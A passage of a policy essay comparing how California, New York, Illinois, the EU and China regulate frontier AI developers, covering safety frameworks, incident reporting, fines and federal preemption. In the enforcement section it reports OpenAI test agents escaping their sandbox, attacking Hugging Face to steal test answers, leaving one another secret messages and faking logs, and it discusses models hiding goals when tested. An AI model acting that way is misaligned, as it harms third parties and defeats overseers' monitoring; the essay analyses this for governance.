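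| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The governance gap is the hardest to excuse, because companies don't need new science to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit. Yet the median score for a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored close to zero on searching for unknown risks. For loss of control, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply.

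Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a retreat from a sensible update. SB 53's justification rule should make this easier and is an improvement over the voluntary system.

But the rule works only if the original promise was clear enough for people to see when the company weakens it. Suppose Birch, the other imaginary company, promises to keep biological risk "acceptable". It can accept twice as much risk next year without rewording its framework, so it has no change to publish. If it had promised to keep the annual probability of a catastrophe below a stated number, it would have to change that number publicly to accept more risk. Several companies also measure their risk against competitors' models, which would allow the whole industry to become less careful without any company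 amending its framework.

### Whether liability leads companies to promise less

SB 53 penalises Alder for its firm promise and spares Birch, which gives lawyers a reason to take firm promises out of frameworks. The counterargument is that frameworks must still cover the required topics and companies must justify changes, which limits how weak a framework can be.

A rough model helps here. Suppose a firm promise earns a company *r* in trust from customers, employees and officials. With probability *q*, the company later wants to get out of it. It can keep the promise and forgo a gain *b*. It can break the promise and face a cost *c* with probability *p*. Or it can amend the promise first, at a cost *a* in bad publicity. If it picks the cheapest option, the promise is worth making when

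*r* > *q* × min(*b*, *p* × *c*, *a*).

If a company can easily amend its framework, it has little reason to avoid making firm promises. But those promises give little assurance to anyone who relies on them, because the company can easily drop them. A larger fine for violations wouldn't change this, since the company would amend its framework instead of breaking it. If the law made amendment harder, the remaining promises would be more reliable, but companies would probably make fewer of them. A legislature that wanted promises to be both firm and reliable would have to require some itself.

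The most important promise in a company's safety framework is to pause on its own, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped theirs. It also finds that these companies and xAI published frameworks that covered more subjects as the American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

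Competition explains the weaker pause pledges better than the laws do. A fine of up to $1 million is a small consideration next to competitive pressure. Anthropic also gave reasons other than the laws for rewriting its policy, and that policy wasn't the one California enforces. By mid-2026, according to the same index, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together under terms each could verify.

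Liability probably affects where companies put their promises more than whether they make them. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal document separate from their main safety policy, which lets them word the legal document carefully and still make ambitious promises in the policy. The law may therefore discourage fewer promises than critics fear, but the state may be unable to enforce the most ambitious ones.

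The legal floor does seem to work for the subjects a framework covers, since Anthropic could drop a subject from its voluntary policy that it couldn't safely drop from its compliance framework. GovAI notes that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations. In July 2026, the compliance framework still listed all of these. It also listed harmful manipulation, which Anthropic hadn't mentioned when it introduced the document the previous December. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and cyber dangers, and the EU's Code requires companies to consider manipulation.

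However, requiring a framework to cover a subject is a weak requirement. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models, offers companies a template framework based mainly on the EU's Code, with example language and blank sections. The template has a section on deciding whether risks are acceptable, but the company still has to make that decision. The EU's AI Office can challenge the decision, whereas in the American states a company can cover every required subject and still lower its standards each year.

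Legislators could let companies amend their frameworks but keep the old version in force for any model already in training at the time of the change. A company could then adapt to new evidence for its next model, but it couldn't remove a safeguard just because its current model was about to fail a test. None of the three states has such a rule.

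## How breaches are found and punished

A company that breaks a firm promise in its framework may still go unpunished, because someone has to notice the breach, prove it and penalize it. The American laws had their first hard test in July 2026, when OpenAI lost control of AI agents it was testing and they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Yet California officials concluded that SB 53 didn't even require a report.

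### Incident reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a general deadline of 72 hours.

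The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, and it is identical in California, New York and Illinois. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
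- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that result in harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a company's best model, for example, the company wouldn't have to report the theft as such until somebody got hurt.

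In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

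Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the definition to the incident soon afterwards. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the fourth category could apply. The models had arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. But the incident also had to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which they thought was the hardest requirement to meet. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

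The case for a report became stronger later that month, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This is much clearer evidence of deception than the public had in July. The state could still argue that the attack didn't show enough catastrophic risk, but I find that argument harder to accept when the models escaped their developer's control and hid what they were doing.

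Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to answer these questions before it knows whether to report, although reports are supposed to help officials answer them. They would require short reports on a much wider range of incidents, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that harm nobody. Officials would also need the power to investigate further. A Californian report currently has to include little more than the date, a short description, and the reason the incident qualifies.

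The EU's Code of Practice has a broader definition that covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks and theft of its weights. A company must report these within five days, even if nobody is injured. It is less clear how far this requirement applies to a model still in testing and not yet on the European market.

### Reports on models inside the company

Large developers send California confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries could be more useful than the incident reports, because many of the most capable models are not on sale when something goes wrong. Both can be submitted through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page.

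However, SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" a company has made, and sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule gives a company a reason to assess its models less rigorously, or not at all. The Act limits this somewhat by requiring a company to describe in its framework how it assesses risks from internal use, and then to do what it described. But the Act doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to check this by inspecting a company or testing a model.

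At the August hearing, seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law's basic design. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and then checks their claims, and the resulting evidence can inform stricter rules later. The report also concedes that California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Since the Hugging Face attack produced no mandatory report, I think the state has so far relied on companies' claims much more than it has checked them.

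### Whistleblowers and auditors

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has skipped a promised test. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

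The whistleblower protections are fairly strong, but they cover only the small group of employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators dropped contractors from the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Alder, the imaginary company that promised a filter and released its model without one, broke the law, so a sales engineer who reported the missing filter would probably be protected. The same engineer at Birch, which promised only to "consider" safeguards, might have no protection, because they would be reporting something dangerous but legal.

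An auditor doesn't depend on anyone inside the company coming forward. So far, only Illinois will require one, every year from 2028.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows what a voluntary arrangement can leave out. OpenAI voluntarily let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and they found a great deal, but the company limited them to 18 days in June and July, even though it had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An Illinois auditor would have to reach a conclusion about compliance, which would be hard to do without checking whether the company applied the safeguards it had promised.

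Annual audits will still find some breaches months after a release. If AI companies choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, some auditors will be reluctant to report breaches for fear of losing a client.

### What the AI Office and the CAC can demand

The EU's AI Office can investigate without waiting for a company to report an incident. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to fix a problem, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's site, WSGR Data Advisor. A company can be fined just for ignoring a request, giving inaccurate information or refusing access.

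The office also has outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers, a complaint form for individuals and businesses, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office's work.

California's attorney general has had a harder time getting information. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If a company treated the AI Office this way, the Commission could fine it without proving that its model was unsafe.

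Chinese officials look for problems before a public launch, through the security assessment and filing. They can also inspect a service later under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, and its provider must explain its training data and algorithms if asked. This gives the CAC much better access than an American attorney general has, although the detailed tests mostly concern content.

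### Who can bring a case and what they must prove

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. A competitor, a customer or a group like the Midas Project can complain publicly or send evidence to the state, but cannot sue under the Act. If the attorney general is too busy to bring a case, or prefers not to antagonise a large employer, the company pays no penalty under the Act.

| | Who brings the case | What they must show | Maximum penalty |
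|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The attorney general | The company broke its framework, made a misleading statement, or failed to file a required document or report | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The attorney general | Much the same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | The company broke the Act, intentionally or negligently | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
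| China, Interim Measures | The CAC and other regulators | The service broke the Measures or another law | No fine of their own; other laws set fines, and officials can suspend the service |

It is easy to prove that a document is missing, but much harder to prove that a company misjudged what its model could do. For some claims, the usual evidence may never be good enough. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a model's behaviour can show that it has an ability, but not that it has no hidden goal. More tests of the same kind don't solve this, because a model that conceals a goal whenever it detects a test produces the same results as a model that never had one.

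Seth and Sankarapu want developers to give outside evaluators access to the model's internal workings as well. They cite one experiment in which simple detectors, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Evaluators need the model's weights or internal activity to use such detectors, and they rarely get either. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to be relied on alone.

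The objection is sound, but it weakens SB 53 less than they suggest. California has to prove that a company broke its own framework, not that a model is safe or unsafe, and a promise to run a certain test or install a certain filter is easy enough to check. They also wrongly include civil penalties among the things legislators dropped from SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047.

The problem is more serious in the EU, where a company has to justify its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. If that conclusion depends on the model having no tendency to evade control, neither the company nor the AI Office can confirm the conclusion from behaviour alone. The office has the right to evaluate models, which would help most here if it studied their internal workings. Otherwise it might learn only after an incident that the company was wrong.

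### What a breach costs

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $128,000 a minute, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune in November 2026. At that rate, California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue.

At the same rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be $68 billion, and a 3% EU fine would be about $2 billion. California would have to prove about 2,000 violations to fine the company as much.

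The EU fine could be much smaller in practice, because the Act bases it on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $5.6 billion and the maximum fine, at 3%, would be about $170 million. For a fast-growing company, the maximum fine lags behind what it can earn from a breach.

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the penalty times the probability of punishment exceeds the gain from the breach. Alder has $2 billion in annual revenue. Suppose that releasing its model a month early, without the filter, adds 10% to that month's revenue, or about $17 million. California might prove that Alder broke its framework, lied about the filter and published an inadequate transparency report. Even if punishment were certain, Alder would pay at most $3 million for the three violations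 and keep about $14 million.

The maximum EU fine for Alder would be $60 million, assuming its turnover was the same the year before. That would deter Alder if it thought the chance of paying the fine was above about 28%. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the chance of punishment would have to be higher to deter it.

Of course, Alder has more to lose than the fine. Customers might leave, and some of their contracts may let them cancel or claim damages if a supplier breaks the law. Safety researchers might resign. Shareholders might sue if the company had misled them. Most of these losses begin when the breach becomes public, whether or not the state ever wins a case. If *e* is the probability of exposure and *R* is the total of these other losses, the condition becomes

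*e* × *R* + *p* × *c* > *b*.

Suppose there is an even chance that the breach comes out, and that half of the breaches that come out lead to the maximum fine. Then *e* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.25. Alder's other losses need to exceed only about $4 million to deter it under the EU fine, but about $33 million under California's $3 million fine. The $33 million is less than 2% of Alder's annual revenue, so bad publicity could quite possibly deter Alder where the fine wouldn't.

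This is the best argument for a disclosure law with small fines. The law can raise *e* even if it does little to *c*. But this works only if companies must disclose embarrassing incidents and customers care about them. A company that believes it is about to overtake its rivals permanently may put *b* in the tens of billions, and then neither California's fines nor the EU's would deter it.

A regulator can do more by stopping a product than by fining the company. The EU can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in serious cases, and Chinese officials can suspend a service. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for monetary penalties, so California has to use other laws to get a court to stop a product.

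### Enforcement in the United States so far

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was the first public accusation under SB 53. OpenAI's reply depended on its claim that the model couldn't work autonomously for long periods. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It cited indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way of measuring this kind of autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

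The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no public case over the release seems to have followed. In such a case, the state would have had to prove that the model had an ability that OpenAI itself couldn't measure properly.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted much more forcefully over Hugging Face. His office announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also reveals that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its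 agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, even though the accusation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" sounds like the violation SB 53 was designed to punish. One likely reason is that the attack itself fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted. Another is that the older laws let the state ask for a court order as well as money. SB 53 expressly preserves these other remedies.

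Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state wants a court to make OpenAI stop such risky activities. A court order limiting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than a $1 million penalty. OpenAI replied that it takes the problem seriously, but that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over something every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

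Other states acted without any frontier AI law. On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop testing its models' most advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it could test them safely. They cited consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama followed with a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe into OpenAI and other developers.

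American companies face legal risk beyond SB 53's penalties. Most of it comes from broad laws that predate frontier AI, which officials enforce after something has gone wrong. Penalties under these laws can be severe, but the laws don't specify in advance which safeguards a company needs. They also give Anthropic or Google little reason to keep a particular promise in a framework unless breaking it would mislead or endanger the public.

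### Enforcement in the EU and China

The AI Office has acted quickly but quietly. It requested information in August, and the Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the office does not appear to have fined a company or withdrawn a model under these rules. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns.

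Four months is too short to judge this approach weak, and dialogue may get better information out of companies than an immediate threat would. But until the Commission imposes a fine, a company deciding whether to break a rule may well underestimate the chance of getting one.

China has enforced its AI rules far more often, though mainly against harmful content and unregistered services. In June 2025 the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and removed about 960,000 pieces of content in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse. The campaign's targets included services that had not completed the required filing and tools that put people's faces or voices into fake material.

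A Chinese company that launches an unregistered chatbot therefore has good reason to expect the CAC to act. There seems to be no public case of Chinese officials punishing a company for losing control of a model, or for failing to test one for dangerous biological or cyber abilities. No binding Chinese rule yet requires those tests, so officials would have had little to enforce.

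## How easily the laws themselves can be changed or overridden

A law adds to a company's promise only as far as the law is hard to repeal, override or quietly stop enforcing.

### Who has to agree to a change

Political scientists use the term "veto player" for any person or body that must agree before a policy can change. George Tsebelis, who developed the idea in *Veto Players* (2002), argued that policies become harder to change as veto players multiply and as their preferences move further apart. Adding a veto player who wants much the same as the others does not make change harder. If three bodies each have an even chance of agreeing to repeal a law, the chance that all three agree is one in eight when they decide independently, but close to one in two when one party controls all three and they think alike.

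A law can also come to an end in several ways, and blocking one of them doesn't help much if another is open. Suppose that in any year a state legislature has a 2% chance of repealing its AI law, a court has a 5% chance of striking it down, and Congress has a 15% chance of overriding it. The numbers are invented, but they show the problem. If repeal were the only danger, the law would have a 90% chance of lasting five years. With all three dangers, its chance of surviving a single year is

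0.98 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.79,

and its chance of lasting five years is about 31%.

Lisa Martin applied similar reasoning to foreign policy in *Democratic Commitments* (2000). She argued that legislatures make a democracy's international commitments more believable, contrary to the common view that they get in the way of cooperation. When a legislature formally takes part in making a commitment, other governments learn whether the legislators who must later pass and fund the necessary laws support it, and the executive finds it harder to back out alone.

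The main objection is that a legislature's approval doesn't bind the next legislature, and sometimes doesn't bind the president either. The US Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Moscow by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and the Trump administration left it in 2019 without asking the Senate. Veto players, whose consent is needed to change the law, also protect the status quo, so where no law exists they can block one from passing.

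Martin was writing about national legislatures, and the US Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have, and they look fairly committed. Repealing SB 53 would normally take a majority in both houses of California's legislature and the governor's signature, and nobody in the Illinois House voted against that state's law. All three laws are more at risk from the federal government than from the states that passed them.

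### What the executive order can do

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by saying so in a statute. Courts can also find a state law preempted because Congress left the states no room to regulate the subject, or because the state law conflicts with a federal one. Federal agencies can preempt state law too, but only under powers Congress gave them.

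On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In response, the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January, mainly to challenge such laws in court, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The Commerce Department was due to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Trump also told other agencies to look for ways to displace state rules, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states.

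None of this cancels a state law, because an executive order instructs the president's own officials and Congress has given the president no general power to override state AI rules. State requirements remain in force until a court blocks them or Congress preempts them, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

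Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* sets out two arguments that federal lawyers might use against the RAISE Act, both of which would also apply to SB 53. One is that a single state burdens interstate commerce by in effect dictating how companies manage their models everywhere. This argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states.

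The other argument, and the more serious threat to the law, is that a duty to publish a safety framework is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California could reply that SB 53 concerns the safety procedures for a commercial product, and that companies choose the content of their frameworks. But if a court struck down the duty to publish, the state would have much less to enforce, because the standard it enforces is the company's own document.

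### Colorado's retreat

So far the Justice Department has targeted other kinds of state law, starting with a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that Trump's order named. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department then joined the case, arguing that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* links the decision to join to both the order and a federal legislative framework that the administration issued in March.

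Colorado quickly gave way when xAI challenged its AI law in court. The state's attorney general joined xAI and the federal government in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). On 27 April a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block it. State legislators introduced a much narrower replacement on 1 May, and it became law on 14 May (McDermott, *Colorado AI law in flux*). The pause also covers the replacement, and the attorney general does not intend to enforce either version before finishing the detailed rules, which are due by January 2027 (LawFuel).

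Colorado adopted a much weaker law five weeks after the lawsuit, before any court had decided whether its earlier law was constitutional. The order could not void the original law, but a credible threat of litigation helped produce a similar result.

Colorado was an easy target, though. Its governor had supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, and the legislature had amended the law before, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The equal protection argument also has no obvious use against SB 53, which doesn't deal with discrimination. The administration seems attached to the Colorado fight. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that in July the administration singled out Colorado's law in a proposal aimed at state AI rules, although the state had already repealed it.

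In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). By early December it did not appear to have challenged the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois. States have also kept regulating AI despite the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that they were increasingly doing so, and Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month. In November the Justice Department went beyond opposing state regulation and set up a task force to coordinate its own enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026)).

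### How the state laws make room for federal rules

California's legislators expected the federal government to act eventually, and SB 53 leaves room to align with future federal standards (McGuireWoods, 2025). California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's rules. A company can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, but breaking them also violates SB 53. The RAISE Act has a similar clause.

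California decides whether a federal rule is good enough, so a weak one doesn't automatically replace the state's. The clause also covers only incident reports, and a company that used it would still have to publish a framework and comply with it. It avoids duplicate paperwork and shouldn't worry a foreign government much. That government may learn more from Governor Newsom's signing statement, which defended California's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as the Future of Privacy Forum reports. This suggests that the state might accept a good federal law without much resistance.

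### The preemption bills in Congress

Congress can override all three state laws with a single statute, and Republicans have tried more than once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, Republican lawmakers were promoting new preemption language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Unlike these earlier attempts, the main proposals of 2026 would replace the state duties with federal ones.

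In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also covered workforce training and international standards, but the frontier model provisions were the most important part for many companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Within a week, a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft (Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026)).

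After seven weeks of revising the frontier provisions, Obernolte and Trahan introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Capitol Releases reports that the sponsors narrowed the preemption, and that the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill. But the preemption still covers the core of the state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a uniform national standard for "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk".

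Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would create a federal release standard after two governors had blocked such standards in their own states.

By then many people wanted Congress to act. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Two days later, Trahan and a Democratic colleague, Don Beyer, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The same month, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI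 development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined another framework (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December, and unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats won November's midterm elections and will control the next Congress, but Trump can still veto what they pass. A federal law that only overrides state laws now looks unlikely, as does one much stricter than Trump wants. The disagreement that has kept Congress from making a national commitment also protects the state laws.

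### Whether a federal law would weaken the commitment

Unlike a state law, a federal law would come from the government that conducts foreign policy. It would also be harder to repeal, because the House, the Senate and the president would normally all have to agree, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. The FRONTIER Act would add the independent audits that legislators removed from SB 53.

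A federal law that only federal officials could enforce could weaken enforcement, because a president could suspend a company's commitment without repealing the law. Suppose Alder, the company that sold access to its model without the filter it had promised, did so under such a law. The new under secretary would work for the president. If the president wanted Alder to stay ahead of a Chinese rival, the administration could decline to pursue the case, and California's attorney general could no longer use SB 53 to bring it. At present, a president who wanted to protect Alder would have to persuade officials in several states, some of whom belong to the other party.

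Under the FRONTIER Act, enforcers could also lose some of the information they depend on. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, whereas SB 53 provides one for at least some employees.

The Senate draft's power to block a model has a similar limitation, because officials can choose not to use it. A foreign government would benefit from knowing that Washington could stop a dangerous release, but it would still have to guess whether the president wanted to.

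A law like the FRONTIER Act would probably make American restraint more credible abroad if state attorneys general could help enforce it. If they couldn't, the commitment would be harder to repeal but easier to ignore. The three-year override in the June draft would have added another problem, because nobody could have known what would replace it in the fourth year.

### What the EU's Digital Omnibus suggests

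The AI Act appears hard to change. To amend it, the European Commission has to propose a change, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have to approve it. The Council usually needs the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

In practice the EU changed the law quite fast. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act, and a Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause. That November the Commission proposed a pause for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. It was part of the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December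 2027 (previously August 2026) and, for AI built into products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028 (previously August 2027).

The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models, and the date for enforcing them, as they were.

The Commission had a good reason for the delay, since companies needed technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, and the standards bodies were late in producing them. Developers of frontier models already had the Code of Practice, so they couldn't make the same complaint. On this view, the delay is weak evidence of how durable the frontier duties are.

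A more suspicious observer in Washington or Beijing would notice that the Commission ruled out a pause and then proposed one within five months. Parliament and the Council didn't stop it, because by then they were also worried about the competitiveness of European companies. This illustrates Tsebelis' point that having several veto players offers little protection when their preferences change together.

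Still, legislators could have changed any part of the Act, and they left the frontier duties alone while using the package to add a ban on "nudification" apps. This is mild evidence that the duties have real support, or at least few opponents in Europe, where Mistral is the only well-known developer that has to worry about them. If a European company built one of the world's leading models, its home government might be less supportive.

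The Commission can also narrow the frontier duties without a new law. It can change the threshold of 10^25 computing operations through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission has good reasons to raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, but doing so would remove the presumption of systemic risk from every model below the new threshold. The Commission would then have to designate those models one by one to keep the duties on them.

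### Who can change a Chinese standard

In China the procedure depends on the type of text. TC260 can revise its own technical documents and its AI Safety Governance Framework. The Standardization Administration issues recommended national standards. A ministry or similar body proposes a mandatory standard and organises the drafting, and the Standardization Administration approves the project. The State Council, China's cabinet, then approves the final text or authorises another body to do so. Officials must invite public comments on the draft, generally for at least 60 days. They also review existing standards at least every five years or so, and can then keep, revise or abolish them.

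A mandatory standard therefore takes some effort to change, but all the bodies involved belong to the executive. The CAC can change its own regulations more easily. In April 2023 it published draft rules for generative AI that required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version, issued in July, only required companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. TC260 dropped its rule on registered foundation models just as quickly. Companies had complained about both rules, and the changes were probably improvements, but no other institution had to agree to them.

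Courts provide little protection against a reversal. Chinese law does not let anyone sue solely to annul a ministry's regulation. When deciding a dispute, a court can decline to apply an unlawful lower-ranking official document, but it can't strike down a CAC regulation. The legislature's standing committee can annul State Council regulations that conflict with national law. The State Council, itself part of the executive, reviews ministries' rules. Amending a national AI law would at least require a public act of the legislature, although the legislature rarely blocks what the leadership proposes.

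In Tsebelis' terms, China has a single veto player, the leadership of the Communist Party. Chinese policies can still last, because the leadership faces no competitive elections and so has no equivalent of an incoming president who cancels a predecessor's programme. An American official can reasonably expect China's controls on AI content to outlast several US administrations, because the Party wants them for its own reasons.

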